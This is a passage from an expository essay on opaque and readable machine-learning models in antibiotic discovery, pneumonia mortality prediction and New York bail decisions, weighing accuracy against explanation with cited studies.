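
Chemists can check a machine's proposal faster than mathematicians can. They add the molecule to a well of bacteria and see by the next morning whether the bacteria have grown. But the program that proposes the molecule is a prediction rule fitted to data, and usually nobody can read it. Antibiotic discovery therefore combines the two kinds of machine search.

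Chemists need such a rule because there are far too many molecules to test. By one common estimate, about 10^60 molecules have the general makeup of a drug, while laboratories can physically screen a few million at most. *A deep learning approach to antibiotic discovery* (Stokes, Yang and colleagues, 2020) reports that laboratories have screened large collections since the 1980s without finding a new antibiotic that reached the clinic.

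### From 2,335 tests to a ranking

Stokes and his co-authors began with an ordinary experiment. They grew *E. coli* with each of 2,335 molecules, mostly approved drugs, and measured how cloudy the liquid became. Of these molecules, 120 cut growth by at least 80%. The researchers then fitted a neural network to the results. The network treats a molecule as a graph, with atoms as points and bonds as lines, and scores it in five steps:

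1. Each bond starts with a list of numbers describing it and its atoms, such as which elements they are and whether the bond is single or double.
2. The program combines each bond's list with those of the neighbouring bonds, using adjustable weights.
3. It repeats this for five rounds in all, so that each list comes to reflect atoms several bonds away.
4. It adds the lists together into one list for the whole molecule and attaches 200 standard chemical properties, because the far ends of a large molecule may not affect each other in five rounds.
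5. A final layer turns the combined list into a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the molecule is to stop *E. coli* growing.

Fitting the network means adjusting its weights until its scores match the laboratory results. In tests on molecules held back from the fitting, a molecule that worked scored higher than one that did not about 90% of the time. Earlier methods relied on chemists to choose which features of a molecule to record. This network builds its own description of each molecule, which improves its predictions but means that nobody can tell from the weights why it made them.

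Stokes and colleagues averaged 20 such networks and scored a library of 6,111 molecules that others had investigated as treatments for human diseases. They tested the 99 highest-ranked molecules that were not in the networks' training data, and 51 of them stopped *E. coli*, compared with 5% of the original 2,335 molecules. From the 51 they chose a molecule that was still in development, had low predicted toxicity and looked unlike the molecules already tested. Other researchers had been studying it as a diabetes treatment. Stokes and colleagues renamed it halicin.

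The researchers who identified halicin wanted an unfamiliar structure because bacteria that resist one antibiotic often resist its close relatives. To measure how similar two molecules were, they listed the small substructures in each and divided the number shared by the number of distinct substructures in the two molecules together. If two molecules have 30 substructures each and share 10, their similarity is 10/50, or 0.2. Halicin's similarity to the nearest known antibiotic, metronidazole, was 0.21.

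The researchers then refitted the networks with their new results and ran a much larger search, scoring 107,349,233 molecules from an online catalogue in four days. Of the 3,260 that scored above 0.8, they tested 23 that were obtainable and had a similarity below 0.4 to every known antibiotic. Eight of the 23 inhibited at least one of five bacterial species. The other 15 predictions were wrong, and testing those molecules took a little laboratory time.

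*Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of Antibiotics*, a review from February 2026, confuses the two searches and credits halicin to a screen of more than 100 million molecules. Halicin came from the library of 6,111, which a well-equipped laboratory could have tested in full, so the machine search saved only a modest amount of work. The search of 107 million is better evidence of efficiency, since no laboratory could have done it by hand.

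### Finding out what halicin does

The researchers could not tell from the score how halicin kills bacteria, so they ran laboratory experiments to find out. They first tried to breed resistant *E. coli*, whose mutations might have revealed the drug's target, but no resistance appeared in 30 days. They then measured which genes the bacteria switched on and off when exposed to halicin. The pattern suggested a problem at the cell membrane. Bacteria store energy by maintaining differences in acidity and electric charge across this membrane, and further experiments indicated that halicin collapses the difference in acidity.

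Halicin reduced bacteria below detectable levels in five of six mice whose wounds were infected with a strain of *Acinetobacter baumannii* that resists the usual drugs. It also cleared *Clostridioides difficile*, which infects the gut, from all four treated mice within 96 hours. It did little against *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, possibly because it cannot get through that species' membrane.

### The fragment behind the score

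Felix Wong and colleagues tried to rank compounds and also explain the ranking. Their 2023 study, summarised in the research briefing *‘Explainable’ AI identifies a new class of antibiotics* (2023), covered more than 12 million compounds. *A generative deep learning approach to de novo antibiotic design* (Krishnan, Anahtar and colleagues, 2025), which later reused their network, reports that it was fitted to results for 39,312 compounds tested on *Staphylococcus aureus*. Wong and colleagues used further networks to predict which compounds would poison human liver, muscle or lung cells, because many substances that kill bacteria are also toxic to people.

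To find the fragment responsible for a high score, a search program trims the molecule. It removes a bond or ring from the edge, scores what is left with the same network, and follows the most promising cuts until it reaches a small piece that still scores highly. If several high-scoring compounds share that piece, chemists have a candidate for a new class of antibiotic. They can check whether the piece is known to be toxic or unstable, buy or make other compounds that contain it, and change the surrounding atoms to improve the drug. They can also disprove the explanation by finding that compounds with the fragment have no effect. In Wong's study, one such class worked against *S. aureus* and related bacteria in the dish and in animals.

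A fragment explains the network's score and shows a chemist which part of the molecule to keep, but it doesn't explain what that part does inside a bacterium. The fragment is often enough to choose the next experiment, and identifying it doesn't reduce the network's accuracy, because the network is unchanged.

### Molecules that no library contained

Krishnan and colleagues used fragments as starting points for new molecules. They scored about 45.9 million fragments for activity against *Neisseria gonorrhoeae*, the cause of gonorrhoea, and removed those that looked toxic, unstable or too similar to known antibiotics, which left about 1.16 million. To test the method, they looked for existing compounds containing any of these fragments, and seven of the 66 they tried stopped the bacteria. Two of the seven shared a fragment, which the researchers named F1. A catalogue of more than six million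 compounds for sale had very few others containing F1, so the researchers generated new molecules that contained it.

One program added, swapped and deleted groups of atoms over five rounds, keeping only high-scoring molecules for the next. The other, trained on about 1.7 million known compounds, grew molecules atom by atom from the fragment F1. Together they produced about 7.5 million molecules containing F1, and filters cut these to 963. The researchers also had both programs design molecules without a starting fragment. In total, they generated more than 36 million compounds, had 24 made, and found that seven worked. The two best, NG1 against gonorrhoea and DN1 against drug-resistant *S. aureus* (MRSA), reduced infections in mice.

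Few of the molecules were made because generating programs often propose ones that chemists cannot make, as *Harnessing artificial intelligence for antimicrobial discovery and optimization*, another 2026 review, warns. These programs can also repeat themselves or imitate their training data. In *SyntheMol-RL*, Swanson, Liu and colleagues (2026) avoid most of the synthesis problem by building only from purchasable parts and well-tested reactions, which still allows 46 billion compounds. Their program learns from each finished molecule which parts tend to lead to good scores and applies this to chemically similar parts, so it doesn't have to score all 46 billion.

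Swanson and colleagues also changed the program to optimise both antibacterial activity and predicted solubility. An earlier version had optimised activity alone and found six potent compounds, but only two dissolved well enough for safety tests in animals. Of 79 compounds made using the new method, 13 were potent, and one, synthecin, stopped MRSA growing in the infected wounds of mice. In their comparison, the method's predecessor found no potent compounds and ordinary ranking found two. The new method's advantage over ranking came entirely from one of its two variants, which found 11 potent compounds, while the other found two.

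### Months instead of years to find a target

Machine search can also help explain a drug that people found without it. *Discovery and artificial intelligence-guided mechanistic elucidation of a narrow-spectrum antibiotic*, published in October 2025, describes enterololin, which attacks a type of *E. coli* linked to Crohn's disease. The researchers found it by physically testing 10,747 molecules. Infected mice given enterololin recovered faster and kept healthier gut bacteria than mice given vancomycin, a common antibiotic. To look for the drug's target, the researchers used DiffDock, a program that predicts how a small molecule fits into a protein. MIT CSAIL's *AI maps how a new antibiotic targets gut bacteria* reports that finding a drug's target normally takes years of experiments.

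DiffDock predicted that the antibiotic targets LolCDE, a group of proteins that *E. coli* needs to build its outer membrane. According to Digital Watch's *MIT AI reveals how antibiotic targets Crohn’s bacteria*, the researchers tested the prediction by breeding resistant mutants, measuring gene activity, and using the gene-editing tool CRISPR to turn down the suspected genes. All three tests supported the prediction, and the work took months. One success is little evidence of how often such predictions are right, but the same experiments would have exposed a wrong one.

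The most advanced reported results for halicin, Wong's class, NG1, DN1, synthecin and enterololin are in animals. In 2024, four years after the mouse tests, researchers were testing halicin on infected roundworms. AIhub's *Using generative AI, researchers design compounds that can kill drug-resistant bacteria* (2025) reported that James Collins, who led the work on NG1 and DN1, was exploring variants with Phare Bio, a non-profit developer, and preparing the best candidates for further preclinical work. The search has sped up the first stage of drug discovery, but the slow and expensive human trials are still to come.

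### Aspirin and intellectual debt

Jonathan Zittrain used drugs as his model for intellectual debt in a 2019 essay for *The New Yorker*. Chemists discovered aspirin in 1897, but a full explanation of how it works came only in 1995. According to the leaflet for modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, its mechanism is unknown. Zittrain thinks only a pedant would refuse a life-saving drug for that reason. Using a single unexplained answer can be worthwhile, since people benefit now and can look for the theory later. He worries about "what will happen when A.I. gets it right" and people stop looking, as quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *The Hidden Costs of Automated Thinking*.

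Zittrain gives three reasons for concern. First, without a theory, nobody can predict where an answer will fail. Students at MIT altered a photograph of a cat in ways no person would notice, and Google's image classifier labelled it guacamole. Second, unexplained answers interact, which may cause failures that do not come from any single system. Third, institutions that can get answers cheaply may stop funding the research that would explain them. Zittrain proposes keeping a public record of where society relies on such answers, so that researchers can tackle the riskiest first.

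Drug interactions are already a problem in medicine. Ten drugs can form 45 pairs and 1,013 combinations of two or more, while 20 drugs can form 190 pairs and more than a million combinations. Nobody can test them all, so doctors discover many interactions after a drug is on sale. Knowing how a drug works makes its interactions much easier to predict. *E. coli* takes in the antibiotic tetracycline using the acidity difference across its membrane, which halicin destroys. It takes in kanamycin mainly using the charge difference, which the bacteria increase to compensate. A chemist who knew this could predict that halicin would weaken tetracycline and strengthen kanamycin, and Stokes and colleagues observed both effects.

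An antibiotic search can leave two things unexplained, why the network ranked a molecule highly and how the molecule works. The first hardly matters once the molecule has passed its tests, just as the validity of a checked proof doesn't depend on how it was found. The second matters because it bears on side effects, resistance and interactions, but researchers can learn more about it at any time by experimenting on the drug. Aspirin is one fixed substance that doctors have watched for over a century, whereas a network used to assess patients produces a new unexplained answer for each one. Aspirin is therefore a weak precedent for such a network, although people who defend unexplained accuracy in medicine often cite it.

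Zittrain's argument therefore has limited force against halicin or synthecin. A company that wants to sell either drug must show trial results to a regulator that can refuse approval, which makes the regulator a forum in Bovens's full sense. Regulators required evidence of safety and effectiveness before machine search was used to find drugs, and they can approve a drug whose mechanism is unknown, as they did with modafinil. But a trial can miss rare harms, and the absence of resistant bacteria during 30 days in a laboratory does not guarantee that none will appear over years of hospital use.

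### The molecules nobody tested

Laboratory tests show which of the molecules that a network ranks highly don't work. Finding the effective molecules that it ranks low requires testing those too. Stokes and colleagues tested the 63 lowest-ranked molecules in the library where they found halicin, and two worked, a rate of about 32 per thousand. If the several thousand molecules in the middle worked at least at that rate, the library would contain more missed antibacterials than the 51 found. This estimate is uncertain because it is based on only two successes, and the true rate among the lowest-ranked molecules could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4% to 11%.

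Halicin itself was nearly missed. It ranked 89th, so a team with the budget for only 80 tests would not have found it. The researchers also ranked the library with five other models, four of which placed halicin between 273rd and 1,987th. They present this as evidence for their choice of network. The comparison supports that choice for halicin, but the other models may have placed different useful molecules near the top, and a comparison based on one known success cannot show whether they did.

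Stokes and colleagues also filtered out high scorers that resembled existing antibiotics, and they based their toxicity predictions on 1,478 molecules, of which only 94 were toxic. They counted a molecule as a success only if it stopped bacteria growing. Growth was a sensible proxy because it is cheap to measure and easy to reproduce, but they acknowledge that drugs could fight infection in other ways. A molecule that made bacteria harmless without stopping their growth would have counted as a failure.

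Conventional screening would also have left nearly all of these molecules untested, so patients are no worse off than before. But many laboratories may come to overlook the same molecules. The Stokes, Krishnan and Swanson teams all scored molecules with versions of one program, Chemprop, and the two later projects also used its scores to guide the design of new molecules. Regulators do not ask about drugs that nobody proposed, so it is up to researchers to find what the searches missed. They could test a random sample of low-ranked molecules in each search and publish how many worked.

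## Predicting pneumonia deaths with a model doctors could not read

Hospitals need to find a model's mistakes before they use it, because a doctor who acts on a prediction is already treating a patient. A chemist, by contrast, can test a promising molecule on a dish of bacteria and discard it if nothing happens. In the mid-1990s, researchers in Pittsburgh decided not to use a neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die, because they had found a mistake in a different model.

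### Who can safely stay at home

Pneumonia put more than 900,000 Americans in hospital in 1987, at a cost of over $3 billion. Treatment at home is far cheaper, usually more comfortable, and avoids exposing patients to infections that spread in hospitals. The Cost-Effective HealthCare project, a collaboration between the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University, aimed to identify patients who could safely stay at home by predicting each one's risk of death.

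*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) describes the project's main experiment. The researchers used the records of 14,199 adults with pneumonia from 78 American hospitals. About 11% of these patients had died. Each record held 46 facts that a doctor could learn soon after the patient arrived, such as age, temperature, blood chemistry and whether the patient had asthma. The researchers fitted eight kinds of model to 9,847 of the records and tested them on the other 4,352.

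One model was a neural network with about 600 adjustable weights, which took 24 hours to fit. Cooper and his co-authors warned that it was hard to see what such a network had learned, or to add medical knowledge that its data lacked. Another was logistic regression, a standard method in medical research, which gives each fact a weight and adds the weights. A third was a set of rules that anyone could read.

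*The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) explains how the project made those rules. One program generated many plausible rules, such as that a patient under 23 with enough oxygen in the blood is at low risk. A second program chose a subset that worked well together. When the chosen rules disagreed about a patient, a vote decided the prediction, with stronger rules counting for more. A patient whom no rule covered counted as high risk.

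The choice depended on how bad each kind of error was. Of the 4,352 test patients, 451 died, so a model that predicted survival for everybody would have been right 90% of the time but useless. Ambrosino and colleagues therefore set the second program to treat a death among "low risk" patients as many times worse than a needless "high risk" label. With a ratio of 30 to 1, the rules labelled 1,521 patients low risk, of whom 15 died, or about 1%, the highest rate the project's doctors considered acceptable. These rules classified only 45% of all patients correctly, because they labelled more than 2,000 survivors high risk.

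### The asthma rule

Rich Caruana, who had worked on the neural networks in the 1990s, described one of the program's rules in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). On one of the project's datasets, the program found that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma are less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, yet the rule described a real pattern in the records. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than the others.

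The records showed P(death | asthma, usual care), the probability that a patient with asthma dies under usual care. A doctor deciding whether to send the patient home needs P(death | asthma, sent home). Suppose that 11 in 100 pneumonia patients die overall, but that among those with asthma, 5 in 100 die with intensive care and 25 in 100 would die at home. A program fitted to the records would estimate the risk for patients with asthma at 5 in 100 and rank them among the safest. If the hospital sent them home because of that ranking, five times as many would die as the program predicted.

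Records held back for testing would have the same flaw, as with the biased labels in the university admissions example. A model that rated asthma as protective would even score better on them than one that correctly rated it as dangerous.

The researchers had recognised the general weakness before anyone used a model. Ambrosino and colleagues pointed out that their records covered only people in hospital, so the rules predicted who would survive there. In 1997 Cooper and colleagues stated that they had to assume a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. This assumption was false for patients with asthma. Cooper and colleagues explained that the ideal data would come from randomly assigning patients to hospital or home, which would be unethical because some seriously ill people would be sent home.

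### Why the researchers dropped the network

If the rules had picked up the asthma pattern, the network almost certainly had too. Caruana and colleagues list several repairs the project could have tried, such as refitting the network without the asthma patients, removing asthma from the list of facts, or recording every asthma patient as a death. None is perfect. If asthma were removed, for instance, the network could still partly infer it from wheezing and chronic lung disease.

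The researchers worried more about errors they hadn't found. Pregnant women with pneumonia might also have received unusually intensive care, and the network would then have learned that pregnancy lowered risk and recommended sending them home. Someone reading a rule-based model could find and delete such a pattern. Logistic regression had also learned that asthma lowered risk, but the researchers could correct this by changing one weight. They decided to use only models they could read.

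Caruana and colleagues present this as a sacrifice of accuracy, which they measure by AUC. A model's AUC is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk score than a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. They report that the networks scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77 on one dataset, while the gap was about 0.02 on the larger one.

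The project's own papers suggest a smaller loss of accuracy. In the 1997 comparison, the researchers used each model to pick out the 10% of patients it rated safest, then the safest 20%, and so on up to 60%, and counted how many of those patients died. At every level, the death rates for all eight models were within one percentage point of each other. The researchers calculated that they would need at least 27,000 patients to show a reliable difference between logistic regression and any other model, and far more in most comparisons.

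The gap between 0.86 and 0.77 comes from a smaller dataset of 2,287 patients, some of whom had been treated at home. Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005), in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, used it to predict deaths, severe complications and certain emergency admissions to intensive care. Their best model averaged ten networks, each with 15,104 weights, and scored 0.863. The readable rules scored 0.851, about 0.01 lower, and the difference was not significant. Logistic regression scored 0.829 when fitted to half the available training records but only 0.774 when fitted to all of them, perhaps because of how the method selected its facts. The wide gap is therefore between the best network and a readable model whose score had fallen when it was given more data.

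Doctors had treated 280 of the 686 test patients at home, and five of them died or had another serious outcome. The network would have sent 394 home, five of whom also had such an outcome. The same paper estimates that this reduction in admissions would have saved about $1.5 billion a year, in 1994 prices, across American emergency departments. But 132 of the 394 had been treated in hospital, and the calculation assumes that they would have done equally well at home. The paper lists this assumption and calls the result preliminary. The same assumption failed for patients with asthma, so the estimate is least reliable for patients whom good hospital care had protected.

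### One curve for each factor

In 2015 Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 records with a generalised additive model. Like logistic regression, it adds up a separate contribution from each factor, but each contribution can follow a curve instead of a straight line. The formula is

log(p / (1 − p)) = β + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₄₆(x₄₆) + a few terms for pairs of factors,

where p is the probability of death, β is a baseline, and each f is a curve that a doctor can look at. The program builds and uses the model as follows:

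1. It fits the curves using many small decision trees, each of which looks at one factor and corrects some of the error left by the earlier trees.
2. It checks all 1,035 possible pairs of factors for effects that the single curves miss, and keeps the most useful. For pneumonia it kept ten, which it displays as coloured maps.
3. It repeats the fitting on 100 random samples of the records and averages the results. Where the samples disagree, the curve is uncertain.
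4. To score a patient, it reads the height of each curve at that patient's value, adds the heights to the baseline, and converts the sum s into a probability, p = 1 / (1 + e^−s).

A baseline of −2.2 corresponds to a 10% risk. Being 86 years old adds about 0.35, and a temperature above 41.5°C adds about 1. If the patient's other factors add up to zero, the total is −0.85 and the risk is 30%. For a 40-year-old with the same fever, age contributes −0.27 instead, and the risk is 19%. A doctor can do this calculation by hand and see which factor changed the risk.

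The asthma term again had the wrong sign. Doctors could set it to zero or change it so that asthma raised the predicted risk, and the rest of the model would keep working because each term is separate. Setting it to zero would still understate the risk, because the model would then treat asthma as making no difference. But doctors can't estimate the right value from the records, which contain hardly any patients with asthma who went without intensive treatment. Somebody has to choose a value using medical knowledge, and a readable model at least lets others see that choice.

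The curves also revealed problems that nobody had noticed in the 1990s. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk of death, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, had received earlier or more intensive care. This supports the project's decision to drop the network, which had probably learned the same patterns. The curve for heart rate was flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute. The researchers found that the hospitals' records gave every heart rate in that range as zero, meaning normal, so that part of the curve was based on no data.

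### The accuracy of the readable model

Caruana and colleagues compared their model with random forests and boosted trees, two methods that combine so many decision trees that nobody can follow the result. They also tested all the methods on a much larger problem, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of going home. The table gives the AUC for each.

| Model | Can a person read it? | Pneumonia deaths | Readmission within 30 days |
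|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Additive model, single curves | Yes | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | Yes | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forest | No | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees (LogitBoost) | No | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

The additive model with pairs scored highest for pneumonia and almost the same as boosted trees for readmission. With 451 deaths in the test set, each pneumonia score has a standard error of roughly 0.01, so the order of the closest models could easily be due to chance. Still, the comparison gives no sign that readability made the model less accurate. It omits the 1990s neural networks, but *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a conference summary of the work, reports that the new model was as accurate as the best of them.

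Part of the additive model's improvement over logistic regression came from the shapes of its curves. In the 1990s, medical experts had grouped age into ten bands, and other measurements into bands as well, because some of the methods could not handle continuous values. When Caruana and colleagues gave the additive model these bands instead of the raw numbers, its AUC fell by about 0.01. The curves learned from the raw numbers were therefore better than the experts' bands, and experts could still inspect them.

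The readmission model was harder to read because it covered 3,956 factors and had more than 4,000 terms, too many for a doctor to read in full. Caruana and colleagues suggest showing only the terms that matter most for each patient. One patient had a predicted 93% chance of readmission, mainly because of 40 earlier hospital stays, 19 of them in the past year. A list like this lets a doctor check a single prediction, but it doesn't give the view of the whole model that was so useful for pneumonia, where somebody might notice a dangerous curve before it affected any patient.

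Readers can draw false conclusions from even a short model. Doctors spotted the asthma term because it contradicted what they knew, but they would probably accept a false pattern that seemed plausible. In the pneumonia model, cancer adds the most risk for the youngest adults, which Caruana and colleagues attribute to childhood cancers that doctors had failed to cure. They may be right, but they report no test of this explanation, and they warn readers not to treat the curves as causal. If the researchers added or removed a factor and refitted the model, the other curves would shift.

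### Is there usually a readable model as good?

Cynthia Rudin of Duke University thinks people give up on readable models far too easily. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) objects both to opaque models and to the common remedy of adding a second program to explain them. The second program only approximates the first. Where the two differ, the explanation is wrong, and a doctor can't tell when this happens.

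Because many models often predict about equally well, Rudin expects at least one of the accurate ones to be readable, although no theorem guarantees this for every dataset. She expects it mainly for tables whose columns are already meaningful, such as age or blood pressure, and whose outcomes depend heavily on chance. Added complexity then does little to improve accuracy. The pneumonia records fit this description well. Another of her examples is a short list of rules for predicting reoffending.

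*Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, a 2025 paper by Kruschel and colleagues, supports her view. They compared several kinds of additive model with common opaque methods on standard tables and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability. But opaque methods have also improved. Hollmann and colleagues reported in *Nature* the same year that TabPFN, a neural network trained in advance on millions of artificial tables, beat boosted trees on small real ones. A readable model that matches boosted trees may therefore no longer match the best opaque model, so anyone relying on the 2015 result should repeat the comparison with current methods.

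*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) summarises Rudin's proposal that nobody should use an opaque model for a decision that deeply affects people's lives without proving that no readable model has similar accuracy. The survey adds that this rule would probably exclude opaque models from almost all such decisions. Taken literally, the rule is almost impossible to meet, because it requires showing that every possible readable model falls short. Heule and colleagues ruled out every candidate for their coloured numbers, but no comparable proof is available for medical records. Rudin's milder and more practical suggestion is that sellers of an opaque model should have to report how well readable methods do on the same task. This would at least stop them from comparing it only with a weak alternative.

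Images are a harder case for Rudin. In *Black-box AI in Medicine*, a doctoral thesis that defends the use of opaque models, Mishra considers it improbable that readable models could match them at classifying images. Unlike a patient's age, the brightness of a single pixel means almost nothing, so a doctor would learn nothing from a separate curve for each pixel. Rudin replies with a different design, a network that compares parts of a new image with parts of stored examples and shows which ones it matched. A person can then see what the network compared, though not always why it treated two patches as similar.

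Mishra also predicts that the gap will widen, because he thinks readable models depend on people building their understanding of a problem into the design, and that understanding will grow more slowly than data and computing power. This concern is reasonable for images but applies less well to the pneumonia model, whose curves came from the records and improved on the experts' bands. Doctors only had to recognise bad curves, which takes much less understanding than drawing the curves themselves.

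### Testing a model instead of reading it

Alex London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, accepts that opaque models may sometimes be more accurate and thinks medicine should prefer them when they are. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), he cites aspirin, as Zittrain does, and adds that persuasive theories of disease have led doctors to give harmful treatments. Explanations in medicine are often incomplete or wrong, so he trusts careful testing more. As Fazelpour summarises it, accuracy and reliability matter more than understanding in health care, which removes the usual reason for giving up accuracy for a readable model.

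London's argument applies only to models validated for the specific task and setting in which doctors will use them. The pneumonia network did not meet this condition, because researchers had tested its predictions on hospital patients, while the project's goal was to decide whom to admit. London would also have kept the network away from patients, so the asthma case is not a counterexample to the argument.

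Caruana (2017), in slides for a keynote talk, goes further than London. He imagines a model fitted to the records of a million patients, with an AUC of 0.95, and says it is not safe to use because an expert "MUST be able to understand and edit" a model first. London would presumably want a clinical trial instead. In 1997 Cooper and colleagues proposed one that avoided sending patients home at random. Some doctors would see a model's predictions and others would not, and all would remain free to make their own decisions. If the doctors with the predictions treated more people at home and their patients did no worse, the model would have proved useful.

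A trial of this kind might still miss the errors that the researchers feared. In a trial of 1,743 pneumonia patients mentioned in the 2005 paper, giving doctors a mortality model's predictions reduced the use of hospital resources without apparent harm. If 1% of such patients were pregnant, the trial would include only about 17 pregnant women, and even a severe danger to them could go unnoticed. A doctor reading the model would immediately see a term for pregnancy. But a trial can reveal harms that nobody thought to look for in the curves, or show that busy doctors ignore the model. A hospital with a readable model therefore has good reason to run a trial as well.

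Fazelpour cites Babic and colleagues, who would put accuracy first in diagnosis but accept a less accurate, readable model for allocating scarce resources, where people are owed a fair procedure. The pneumonia model has features of both cases. It estimates how ill a patient is, but the project wanted the estimate to save money on hospital beds, and a patient sent home on that basis could fairly ask why.

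### What a simple rule ignores

Rudin and London both treat readability as worth having if nothing is lost by it. In *Simplicity Creates Inequity* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan argue that simplification, one way of achieving readability, has a drawback that people overlook. They consider a decision-maker who ranks applicants and accepts those at the top. A simple rule groups applicants by some of their recorded features, ignores the rest, and gives everyone in a group the group's average score. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that for every such rule, some more complex rule selects better applicants overall and also accepts more people from a disadvantaged group.

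An invented example shows how this can happen. A hundred applicants for a course have passed an entrance test, and on average 60% of them would complete the course. Thirty are from a disadvantaged group, and ten of those thirty have excellent school records and a 90% chance of completing. If the college follows a simple rule that uses only the test and fills its 50 places at random from the hundred, it can expect 30 completions and 15 disadvantaged students. If it admits those ten first and fills the other 40 places at random from the remaining 90 applicants, it can expect about 32 completions and 19 disadvantaged students.

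The proof assumes that two applicants with identical full records are equally likely to succeed, regardless of group, and that strong records are relatively more common in the advantaged group. Under these conditions, a simple rule that ignores part of the record has a second bad effect. It gives a decision-maker who wants good results a reason to count membership of the disadvantaged group against applicants, because membership becomes a clue to what the rule ignored. With the full record, group membership would add no information about an applicant's chance of success.

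The theorem shows that a better complex rule exists, but not that a particular opaque model is that rule or that a program will find it. In the example, the improved rule also has to favour disadvantaged applicants over others with equally good records, which the law may forbid. Being simple in this sense is also different from being readable. A rule that sorts pneumonia patients by age alone is simple because it ignores the other 45 facts about each of them. The additive model uses all 46 and can give almost every patient a different score, so the theorem's objection to lumping people together does not apply to it in the same way. The objection is much stronger against the checklists and short scoring rules that people often propose as the readable alternative.

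### What people choose when asked

Patients and the public have had less say in this dispute than philosophers and computer scientists. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer et al., 2021) reports the results of two citizens' juries in England, in which a cross-section of the public heard evidence and deliberated for several days before voting. The jurors compared systems that offered different mixtures of accuracy and explanation. They favoured accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching donated kidneys to patients. For recruitment and criminal justice, they valued explanation at least as much as accuracy, partly because an explanation helps a rejected applicant do better next time and helps people find bias in a system.

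In *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Nussberger and colleagues report a similar tension from a series of surveys. People wanted to understand AI systems in a wide range of uses, especially when the stakes were high or resources were scarce. But when they had to choose between understanding and accuracy, they prioritized accuracy under those same conditions. Quoting only one of these results would make the public seem either to demand readable models or not to care much about them.

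Both studies made people choose between accuracy and explanation, so the answers show only what people want when they can't have both. The 2015 comparison found that both were possible for the pneumonia records. Respondents also have to take the stated accuracy on trust. The neural network had the highest score, but that score measured how well it predicted deaths among people whom doctors had already decided to treat in hospital. It gave no indication of what would happen to a patient with asthma who was sent home, so a juror who heard only that the network scored highest would have had good reason to choose it.

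## Deciding who waits for trial in jail

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides, often within minutes, whether the accused person goes home or waits for trial in jail. Many judges set money bail, a sum the person must post to be released, and people who cannot raise it stay in jail. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) cites an estimate that about two-thirds of inmates in American jails are awaiting trial.

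The decision depends on a forecast of whether the person will come back to court and stay out of trouble, so a fitted rule seems suited to it, but bail records don't show what jailed defendants would have done if released. This is a worse version of the problem the pneumonia researchers faced, since their records at least showed how patients with asthma fared under intensive care.

### A simulation of New York's judges

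In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) used 758,027 bail decisions from 2008 to 2013 to ask how much better a prediction rule would have done than New York City's judges. The judges had released nearly three-quarters of the defendants, and about 15% of those released later missed a court date. New York law allowed judges to consider only the risk of missing court, whereas most states also let them consider public safety. The researchers' program therefore had an unusually clear objective, which was to predict that one risk.

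The program fitted boosted trees, one of the unreadable methods from the pneumonia comparison. It used the charge, the defendant's criminal record and the defendant's age, all of which the judge could also see, but not race. The researchers tested the model on cases held back from training and set aside another 203,338 until the analysis was final.

The judges had released almost half of the 1% of defendants whom the model rated riskiest, and 56% of those they released missed court. In the main simulation, the model decides every case. Crime falls by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or the number of people in jail falls by up to 41.9% with no more crime. "Crime" here includes missing court, the outcome that the New York model predicted. The judges jailed about 260 of every 1,000 defendants, and about 110 of the other 740 missed court. The model could have reduced the number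 who missed court to about 83 without jailing more people, or the number jailed to about 150 without more people missing court.

### Filling in the missing outcomes

To reach these figures, the researchers had to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. Such estimates can be wrong because judges notice things that aren't in the file. Suppose 100 defendants have identical files. The judge releases the 50 who have a relative in the courtroom, and 10% of them miss court. The judge jails the other 50, of whom 40% would have missed court if released. The program is trained only on the 50 who were released, so it predicts a 10% risk for all 100, when the true figure is 25%.

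Kleinberg and colleagues got round this by using the differences between judges. Courts assigned cases in a way that was close to random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar mixtures of defendants. The comparison works like this:

1. Take the defendants whom the most lenient judges released. The records show which of them missed court.
2. Use the model to jail the riskiest of these people, one after another, until the share still free equals the share that a stricter group of judges released.
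3. Count the missed court dates among the people still free, and compare the total with the stricter judges' own total.

Suppose the lenient judges release 850 of 1,000 defendants and 130 miss court, while the stricter judges release 750 of 1,000 and 105 miss court. The model picks 100 of the 850 to jail. If 40 of those 100 had missed court, 90 people who missed court remain, 15 fewer than under the stricter judges with the same number in jail. This calculation doesn't require guessing how jailed people would have behaved, because the lenient judges released all 850 people the model chose from. In New York, the model beat the stricter judges in comparisons of this kind.

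The method can show that the model is better than judges at choosing which additional defendants to jail, but it cannot test the release of people whom even lenient judges jailed. The main simulation releases some of these people and assumes their outcomes would match those of released defendants with similar files. The researchers also tried less favourable assumptions and still found part of the gain. The 41.9% figure will remain an estimate until a court uses a model to make these decisions and measures the results.

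### Aims the model never had

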